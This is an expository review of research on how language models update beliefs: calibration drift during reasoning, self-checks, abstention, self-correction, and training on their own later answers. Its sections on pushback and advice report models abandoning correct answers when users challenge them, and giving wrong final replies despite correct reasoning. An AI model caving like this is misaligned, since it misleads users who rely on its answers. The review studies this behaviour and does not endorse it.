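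In forecasting, where the outcomes later became known, combinations of model and prompt with larger scores also had larger Brier losses. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. A score near zero corresponded to a loss slightly below that, and a score of 0.04 to a loss above it. He et al. found no such link for paper acceptance, and suggest that conference decisions are too noisy a standard. The comparison also ignores the sign of the score, so it can't show that entrenchment does more harm than the opposite error.

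### Timid first beliefs or overconfident last ones

The slope describes a set of questions, whereas the martingale property concerns what a believer expects on one question, so a positive score does not prove that the reasoning is biased. A coherent forecaster might have no reason of its own to expect its probability to rise from 0.7, yet still raise it on most of the questions where it starts at 0.7, because its initial beliefs are underconfident.

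Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.7 on half its questions and 0.3 on the rest, and reasoning moves these to 0.8 and 0.2. Its score is 0.5. If events in the first group happen 80% of the time and those in the second 20%, the later beliefs are correct, and reasoning lowers the average Brier loss from 0.17 to 0.16. If the frequencies are 70% and 30%, the initial beliefs are correct, and reasoning raises the loss from 0.21 to 0.22. The score is the same in both cases because the beliefs are the same.

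*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that each forecast in a sequence is calibrated, given the forecasts so far, if and only if the forecasts followed by the outcome form a martingale. So a predictable drift between two forecasts shows that calibration fails somewhere in the sequence, but finding where requires the outcomes.

A calibrated forecaster's average Brier loss is the average of p(1−p), which can't exceed 0.25. Where the loss in the forecasting results was reliably above 0.25, the forecasts were therefore not calibrated, and underconfident first beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the miscalibration, since the first beliefs may have been badly calibrated too.

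He et al. also report that reasoning tended to move beliefs slightly closer to the truth. This doesn't clearly support the timid reading, because they measured distance from the truth as absolute error, which rewards exaggeration even when it makes the Brier loss worse.

The score also leaves out the constant in the fitted line, so a model whose beliefs always ended 0.1 higher than they started would score zero. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a more worrying case, an idealised model that picks a hypothesis at random according to its initial probabilities and then writes reasoning that rarely contradicts it. Suppose such a model starts at 0.7 for rain. It becomes certain of rain 70% of the time and certain of dry weather the other 30%. Its later beliefs average 0.7, so the martingale property holds and the expected score is zero. But if 0.7 was the right probability and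 the reasoning contained no information, its expected Brier loss has doubled from 0.21 to 0.42.

Some real reasoning resembles this. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to its eventual answer as it reasoned about maths problems with pictures. The probability rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Some rise is inevitable because the tracked answer was the one the model ended up choosing, but useful reasoning should raise the probability of right answers more than that of wrong ones.

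### Whose belief the score measures

The beliefs in the Martingale Score study are GPT-4o's estimates, not the models' own reports. He and colleagues considered stated confidence and token probabilities unreliable, so they had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and give a probability after every step. The instructions asked for GPT-4o's own assessment, as "an independent third-party observer". GPT-4o also gave the starting belief, recorded before the first step.

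Other judges gave probabilities similar to GPT-4o's. The correlations with GPT-4o were 0.75 to 0.78 for three other language models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for two human readers who each judged about 20 problems. So the probabilities aren't arbitrary, but the judges could agree and still be wrong about what the reasoning model believes.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer throughout but gives its arguments one at a time. A reader's belief in that answer might rise from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8. A perfectly rational reader would learn that this model's arguments keep supporting the same answer, and would jump to 0.9 after the first one. The positive slope would then show that GPT-4o was slow to learn this pattern.

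There is evidence that this happens on some questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from the models' internal activity. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could predict the answer long before another language model could tell it from the text. On hard science questions, the accuracy of the two methods rose more nearly together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. It isn't clear which kind of question an open-ended forecast is more like. Computing the Martingale Score from internal activity would be the obvious way to find out, but nobody seems to have done it.

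Random misreadings have the opposite effect. If the judge reads a steady belief of 0.7 as 0.8 at one step and correctly at the next, the belief seems to fall from a high starting point. If the judge reads it as 0.6, it seems to rise from a low one. Akke and colleagues show that for a perfectly rational believer, independent errors of this sort produce a slope of

−σ² / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.1, the slope is −0.2, which would swamp any of the averages in the table. In a simulation with milder noise, an ideal reasoner scored −0.035. After a correction that uses the previous belief as a stand-in for the noisy current one, it scored 0.002.

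He and colleagues did not make this correction, so independent errors would have made their positive scores too low. The bias is probably smaller than the formula suggests, because one judge filled in all the beliefs for a chain at once. It likely repeated its mistakes from one step to the next, and repeated errors cancel out when the change in belief is calculated.

### Models trained to reason

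The models in that study are old now, and only DeepSeek R1 had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. He and colleagues say they did not study such models systematically. R1's nine chain-of-thought scores were all positive and averaged about 0.05, and in the study's regression R1 showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models.

Akke and colleagues tested five newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the opposite pattern. The models had to find the best recipe in sets of published chemistry and biology experiments. They proposed a batch, saw the results, and proposed another, usually for ten rounds. A judge read the models' reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best recipe. Even after the correction for noise, the slopes were negative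 in every round, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. This held whether the prompt gave the chemicals' real names, only their properties, or unrelated labels such as types of car.

So these models seem to overreact to new data. That doesn't contradict the earlier study, in which models reasoned without new data. The negative slope could also come from first guesses that were too confident and that the results rightly corrected. Consistent with this, beliefs moved about three times as far in the first round as they did later.

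When a problem supplies all the numbers, reasoning models do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from the results of invented tests, and specified the probabilities so that the correct belief after each test could be calculated. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct beliefs exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When no exact formula existed, they could approximate the correct beliefs by writing and running code. This supersedes the negative result of 2024, at least for models that can reason before answering. It is less informative about questions such as who will win an election, where the model must also judge how much weight to give the evidence.

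A smaller piece of evidence comes from logic puzzles in which later information overturns an earlier conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type, but turning on extended reasoning in one model, Qwen3-32B, suppressed it. Drift may also fade as a model keeps answering. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model that answered the same question repeatedly drifted mostly in its first few answers, which matters for training a model on its own later answers.

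### Stopping now or carrying on

There are at least two ways to measure a model's belief halfway through its written reasoning. One is to cut the reasoning off and make the model answer immediately. Another is to let the model finish many times from that same point and count how often it gives each final answer.

The counts have the martingale property automatically. If 70% of all continuations end in 42, the share may be higher or lower after the next sentence, but it averages 70% over the sentences the model might write. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) followed such shares through the reasoning of sixteen open models in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. In one example, the answer 12 leads at first and 18 later overtakes it. Even a dramatic reversal can't be evidence of a predictable bias in these shares, because the earlier shares already counted the continuations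 in which it happens.

The immediate answer has no such guarantee. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compared immediate and eventual answers on competition maths, using six small reasoning models. They proved that the average accuracy gained by stopping equals the chance that the immediate answer is right minus the chance that the eventual one will be. A forecast of the eventual answer is therefore not enough to decide when to stop. If two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second, only the first should stop.

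Zhou and colleagues tested how often longer reasoning does harm. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer and continued the reasoning from each point four times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Some loss was almost certain, because answers that were already right could not improve. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

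The familiar graphs in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer are also misleading because chains on easy problems finish early, so those still running at 4,000 tokens are mostly on hard ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. But the chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points over that stretch. The fall came entirely from other chains finishing, mostly with correct answers, and leaving the group. The same was true in every setting where the accuracy of unfinished chains fell.

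This improvement is predictable but not irrational. The forecaster with charts to study also knows that its expected loss will fall, but it can't know whether its probability of rain should go up or down. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the right answers would have raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1% for this model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for one with 7 billion parameters. None of the realistic rules that Zhou and colleagues tried improved accuracy while saving computation.

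However, they could make the immediate answer drift in a known direction. At 90 of the points where the small model was right, they inserted a claim into its reasoning that it had made an error and that the answer was a certain wrong number. When the model had to answer at once, it was right only 32% of the time and usually gave the inserted number. If allowed to keep reasoning, it ended with the right answer 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the interruption. Anyone who knew this pattern could improve on the immediate answer without further reasoning by going back to the model's answer from before the insertion.

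## When a model checks its own answer

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia 50 times, and it answers "Sydney" 45 times. They then show it the question with the answer "Sydney" and ask whether the answer is correct, and it gives "True" a probability of 40%. The model's two responses seem inconsistent.

The 90% is a share of sampled answers. The 40% comes from a self-check, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed at Anthropic. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and asks for one word, True or False. Nobody needs to sample the reply, because the model's output already contains a probability for each word. Other words get some probability too, so the self-check rescales:

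P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Expected Brier loss calculated from either figure is lowest when the model reports that same figure, so choosing between them requires knowing where each comes from and how often it has been right.

### Why 90% can turn into 40%

A model trained with a reward for correct answers tends to write its best guess nearly every time, however unsure it is. That reward never acts directly on the word "True" in a separate prompt that asks whether the answer is correct. So if a model writes an answer 90% of the time but gives "True" a probability of only 40%, the 40% could be its belief and the 90% could result from a policy of giving its best guess.

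The self-check has its own bias, because its prompt contains the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that a model with little information about a topic is biased towards accepting whatever claim is in its prompt. It might give a 60% probability to the claim that a person was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B check ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The probabilities for a question often added up to more than 100%, and the totals were higher on average when the model had answered the question wrongly.

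Checking can also be easier or harder than answering. In the logic problem SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding them may take a long search, but checking a proposed solution is simple. A model can check a trivia answer only against the memory that produced it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of task, measuring how much more often an answer was right if the checking model had accepted it. The gain was largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

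Models gained least from checking their own work, and the more accurate ones were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One reason may be that they had already checked. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2% of older models' solutions. Favouritism may also contribute. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models preferred their own answers to other models' answers, and more strongly when their own were wrong. But some errors are hard to see. On the frontier maths problems in *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions.

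### When the check favours another answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" and then, when checking its answer, gives it a 40% chance of being right. If the question has only two possible answers, a consistent model must give the other one 60%, so the check recommends switching. If there are more than two, the 40% alone isn't enough to recommend switching, and one has to check the other answers too. If "Canberra" gets 30% and "Melbourne" 10%, "Sydney" is still the best answer and the check only lowers the model's confidence in it. If "Canberra" gets 55%, the check recommends "Canberra".

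When the probabilities add up to more than 1, Wang and Stengel-Eskin divide each by the total, after adjusting for candidates that overlap. If "Sydney" gets 0.4, "Canberra" 0.7 and "Melbourne" 0.5, this gives 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31. The division changes the confidence in each answer but not which answer is most probable.

Such disagreements are common. Qwen3-8B's most probable answer also had the highest self-check score on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. That count doesn't show which answer was right more often on the other 408. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use both sources by averaging the rescaled self-check with the answer's share of the samples. With ten calls to the model, this gave better confidence estimates than agreement among 100 samples.

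### When the check beats answer probability

A self-check costs an extra call, so it should beat the probabilities that the model produces anyway. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (hard school science) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). The self-check was

σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

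Each ℓ is the log of the total weight the model puts on spellings of the word, such as "True" and "TRUE", before it converts the weights to probabilities. This equals the ratio given earlier.

For comparison, Phalod scored each option by the log-probability of its text, either summed or averaged over the tokens. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

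| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

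The check clearly helped on science questions for the three models that answered about half or more correctly. The other two were right only 28% of the time, close to guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length, which this test didn't allow, so its result may be a poor measure of how well it can check. On TruthfulQA, the summed probability beat the self-check for every model. A model that has learned a popular misconception will probably also accept it when checking its answer. TinyLlama's self-check scored 0.36, which is worse than guessing, so trusting the answers it rejected would work better than trusting the ones it accepted.

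For a user who wants the model to answer only when it is fairly sure, self-checks improve only a little on the better baseline. If Qwen-7B answered just the half of the science questions with the highest self-check scores, 12% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 15% if it used the summed probability to choose the questions.

Good ranking also doesn't make the probabilities reliable. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B's self-check ranked answers better than the averaged probability did, but it had a higher Brier loss, 0.36 compared with 0.26. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Post-processing with marked examples could fix much of this, and it can leave the ranking unchanged.

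### Stated confidence, self-check and agreement

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three signals in two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model stated a confidence with each answer, judged the answer in a second call, and answered three more times so the researchers could check whether the answers agreed. The test used only 100 trivia questions, one of which the researchers dropped because its answer was disputed.

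| Signal | DeepSeek: AUROC | DeepSeek: Brier loss | Sonnet: AUROC | Sonnet: Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Self-check | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement of three more answers | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the small differences between stated confidence and the self-check mean little. Agreement did clearly worse than either. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's. Three extra answers also allow only four levels of agreement (zero to three matches), so agreement can rank answers only coarsely.

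Rewording the self-check question without changing its meaning shifted the score by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and moved 4 to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Automatic marking also wrongly rejected four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's, an error that can make a model look overconfident when it was confident and right.

### Whether confidence makes a model abstain

A model's self-check might have no connection to what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option, declining to answer, the model declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Each 0.1 increase in the calibrated probability of its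 first answer lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. This confidence predicted declining much better than question difficulty did.

To test for causation, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to new ones. The model declined to answer 28.2% of questions without interference, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

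They attribute about two thirds of this effect to shifts in confidence. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of the "decline" option, and the model declines whenever that option is the most probable, so the link is partly true by definition. They also chose the 50 questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of declining, so the added activity may carry an inclination to decline as well as doubt about the answer. The result is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it declines, but weaker evidence that this is a belief about being right.

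The models also rated their own earlier answers in a separate prompt. These ratings were worse than answer probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models tested, they helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for answer probability.

Models followed stated thresholds only loosely. GPT-4o was told to answer if it was more than about 46% sure, but it declined half the time when its confidence was 80%. That looks too cautious under the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, but the prompt described declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which makes declining more attractive.

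### Revising without new information

A check can also lead the model to change its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes got worse. If a model starts with accuracy a, loses a share f of its right answers and fixes a share r of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises only when

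(1 − a)r > af.

When a model is right 90% of the time, checking its own answers improves its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it makes wrong.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers without outside help. The table shows the lowest and highest results as percentages of all questions.

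| Test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 3.0–32.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 1.8–14.8% | 0.4–9.6% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 4.0–15.5% | 2.9–13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 9.0–15.5% | 6.0–9.3% |

On SAT, where checking is easy, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, so the negative conclusion of 2023 no longer holds for such tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 13.5% to 20%, but the model judged its own answers poorly. It abandoned correct answers on 8.5% of the questions, more than half of those it had first got right, and gained overall because it had so many wrong answers to change.

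### "Are you sure?"

How far a challenge should move a model depends on how much more likely the challenge is when the answer is wrong than when it is right. An experimenter who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer provides no evidence. Real users may question wrong answers more often. If they do so twice as often, a model's belief of 0.9 in its answer should fall to 0.82, because the odds drop from 9 to 4.5. If only two answers are possible, the model should switch only if the challenge is more than nine times as likely after a wrong answer.

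In 2023, models changed their answers much too easily when challenged. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried several challenges, including one from a user who claimed to have a PhD in linguistics, and found that accuracy usually dropped. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test with 200 maths and reasoning questions, on models that newer releases have since replaced.

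| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 changed more correct answers after the mild question than after the flat contradiction. This is hard to explain as a response to evidence, since a contradiction is surely at least as strong a sign of error as a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, so the effect seems to depend on what each model learned in training.

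*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pushback, a small Qwen model abandoned 42% of its right answers and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones. For a small Llama model, the figures were 43% and 14%. At those rates, pushback lowers the accuracy of any model whose first answers are right more than about a quarter of the time.

### Advice and arguments

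Advice from a source of known accuracy is evidence, and one can calculate how far it should move a belief. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what a second, fictitious model had answered and how often that model was right. If Gemma's confidence is 0.9 and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.79. It should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

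When the prompt hid its first answer, Gemma switched far too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a two-way question, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip. Gemma still usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own answer was above 0.77. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far.

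Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. With no advice, its confidence in that answer was 0.21 too high, and it never changed the answer. Opposing advice changed the answer 39% of the time when it was shown, compared with 85% when it was hidden. The same model can therefore hold to an answer too firmly or give it up too easily, depending on what is in the prompt.

A specific objection is harder to assess because it may be a good one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed each model an argument against one of its correct answers. With their reasoning modes off, seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of these answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%. Ten-sentence arguments were on average hardly more effective than single sentences, which suggests that the models were not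 mainly weighing the content. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by 7 points on average. The test included only initially correct answers, so it can't show how often a good objection would have corrected a wrong answer.

Reasoning before replying doesn't always protect a model's answer from pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under repeated pressure and found cases where the chain of thought still reached the right answer but the reply gave a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-32B, because the other two open models gave in too rarely to support firm conclusions. Another 10 to 16% of the chains in question were too ambiguous to classify. In the clear cases, a user who could read the chain could still recover the right answer.

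## Training a model on its own later answers

If a model's later answers are better than its first ones, its developers can train it to give the later answer straight away. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned partly this way. Its network suggested moves, and a search of 1,600 steps used those suggestions to choose a move. Training taught the network to suggest what the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to copy.

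*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) proposed extending AlphaGo Zero's training method to other tasks to build AI that is both capable and safe. A question-answering model could call itself many times, for example to split a question into parts and answer each one, and then learn to predict the result directly. In the version OpenAI describes, people split each task into pieces that the current model can solve, and the solutions become training data for the next round.

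Such training stops changing the model once its first answers match those it reaches with extra computation, but both may be wrong. AlphaGo Zero has some protection against this because every game has a winner, which the network also learns to predict. In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than the general method in this sense.

### Pulling the first answer towards later ones

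In the experiments in *From Drift to Coherence*, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and tells the model to write a long list of answers, one letter per line. The model sees its earlier letters when it writes the next one, and researchers can read its probabilities at every step. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. They drifted less when the prompt also included "seed answers", which the model had given when asked the question directly in separate calls.

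The drift violates the martingale property, and the paper tries to train it away. The training loss compares the model's predictions for two places in the list, no more than six answers ahead, each averaged over many sampled lists:

loss = −Σ p_later(a) log p_earlier(a), summed over the possible answers a.

Training treats the later probabilities as fixed and adjusts the earlier ones. The loss is log loss with the later belief in place of the outcome, so it is lowest when the earlier belief matches the later one. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.7 at the start of the list and 0.5 by the sixth answer. The loss is 0.78, and starting at 0.5 would reduce it to 0.69. Moving to 0.5 is an improvement only because the loss is calculated from the later belief. Calculated from the earlier belief, the expected log loss is 0.61 for staying at 0.7 and 0.69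 for moving to 0.5.

A theorem guarantees that the trained model nearly satisfies the martingale property, under three conditions. First, the averages over sampled lists must approach the model's real probabilities as the number of lists grows. Second, every pair of places must have some chance of appearing in training. Third, after training, the earlier and later predictions must differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε, whatever the model has written so far. Most of the result follows from the third condition, which assumes that training has succeeded. Under that condition, no answer's probability can differ between the two predictions by more than √(ε/2), which is 0.1 if ε is 0.02. A model that answers C to every question meets the third condition perfectly, because nothing in the loss depends on which answer is right.

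The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions each from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, and 100 from TinyMMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

| Method | TinyMMLU: accuracy | TinyMMLU: calibration error | ARC: accuracy | ARC: calibration error | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 61.2% | 0.25 | 80.5% | 0.13 | 78.0% | 0.11 |
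| List, no seeds | 46.0% | 0.18 | 62.6% | 0.16 | 50.0% | 0.13 |
| List, one seed | 59.2% | 0.15 | 77.8% | 0.17 | 74.0% | 0.15 |
| List, five seeds | 61.2% | 0.13 | 80.7% | 0.13 | 78.0% | 0.20 |
| Trained, one seed | 62.3% | 0.12 | 81.5% | 0.19 | 78.0% | 0.11 |
| Trained, five seeds | 62.2% | 0.16 | 80.5% | 0.08 | 77.0% | 0.07 |

Without seed answers, the settled belief was far less accurate than a direct answer. Training with seeds kept accuracy within about a point of that of direct answers. With five seeds, the trained model was better calibrated than the direct answers on all three tests, but with one seed it was less well calibrated on ARC-Challenge. On TinyMMLU, calibration with five seeds was better without the training than with it.

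Log loss improved more clearly. The direct answers to CommonsenseQA had a log loss of 3.04, worse than the 1.61 from giving all five options equal probabilities, because the model was extremely confident in some of its wrong answers. Using the list with five seeds reduced the loss to 0.88, and training reduced it further to 0.79. On ARC-Challenge, however, training raised the five-seed loss from 0.76 to 1.28.

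### Whether the settled belief is the true one

The paper describes the settled distribution as the model's "true" belief, which the model has but cannot reach immediately. But probabilities can settle without reflecting any earlier belief. For example, suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls has the martingale property and eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that tends to repeat the letters in its context could behave similarly.

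The paper averages over many lists, which removes this kind of luck. For the urn, the average is one half, the share it started with. Whenever the martingale property holds from the start, the average equals the first belief, so there is no need to wait for the settled one. If the property fails, the first and settled beliefs differ, and, as with drift during reasoning, the only way to tell which is better is to compare them with the right answers.

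The prompt also makes the settled belief hard to interpret. It tells Llama to assign a probability to each option and then write 100 letters as independent random draws, ignoring the letters already written. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would not drift. So the drift may partly measure how badly the model imitates a random number generator, and the long instructions may explain some of the drop from 78% to 50%.

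The seed answers are the strongest evidence against the "true belief" description. The paper argues that, on average, the seeds leave the settled belief unchanged. That would follow if they came from the same prompt as the list, but they come from the direct question, and adding five of them raised accuracy from 50% to 78%. The same model therefore has at least two settled beliefs about the same questions. I would rather call each the belief that a particular prompt produces. The paper warns that its method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct.

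### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning replaces the settled list with a vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question without an answer key and treated the most common one as correct. Answers that matched it got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. They trained the model on these rewards and then took a new vote. Since a vote is often more accurate than a single answer, the hope is that the trained model can match the vote's accuracy with just one answer.

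In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out how this training changes a model's answers to a single question. If each round penalizes the model, with strength β, for moving away from where it started that round, the optimal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Real training takes a smaller step in the same direction.

Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the model's most common answer. The model starts by giving the right answer, 42, in 40% of its attempts, 36 in 30%, and various other answers in the rest. Over four rounds, the share of 42 rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. If the right answer were 36 instead, the votes and rewards would be exactly the same, so 42 would still rise to 91%, and the share of right answers would fall from 30% to 4%.

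He and colleagues prove that the model becomes certain of its initial majority answer, assuming that this answer stays in the majority and its share keeps rising. *Co-RL* (2026) has a similar result for a model whose answers are either right or wrong. Training pushes the chance of a right answer towards 1 if it is above one half and towards 0 if it is below.

If training affected each question separately in this way, final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the first vote was right. Zuo and colleagues got better results than that. On one set of competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial vote. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA's science questions.

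Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to "lucky hits". At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most answers were wrong and differed from the majority. This explanation is weaker than it looks. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 17% of the samples and the right answer has 5%, then 78% of the rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to that wrong answer.

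Some of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the small model's replies averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 26% were right. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right. A model can learn to be brief even from questions where the majority answer is wrong. This fits a result from He and colleagues, who trained a model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong and found that it began to solve two other problems it had previously failed.

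### Making good answers cheaper to find

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create new information by training on its own output, but argue that this training can reduce the computation needed to find an answer. They call this "sharpening", which means shifting probability towards the responses that the model itself rates most highly.

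The simplest rating is the probability of the whole reply. Suppose 60% of a model's replies start with "A", followed by one of three equally likely endings. The other 40% start with "B", always followed by the same ending. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a reply that starts with "A" and has a probability of 20%. The most likely complete reply starts with "B" and has a probability of 40%. Finding the most likely long reply can require a huge search, although the model can easily calculate the probability of any reply it is shown.

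A model counts as sharpened if it gives nearly all its probability to its original favourite response on nearly all prompts. The number of samples needed to sharpen it depends on coverage, which is the average across prompts of one divided by the favourite's original probability. If the favourite has a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, coverage is 100, and the model needs about 100 samples to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and rates responses needs more samples as coverage grows. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely responses can sometimes avoid this increase.

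They tested the idea by sampling 50 responses to each prompt and training the model on the one it rated most likely. Compared with picking the most likely word at each step, this raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% on MATH and 12% on a logic test, but by only 2% on grade-school maths. These are relative gains, measured at the best point in training. In related tests without training, taking more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its ratings to be informative or because the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

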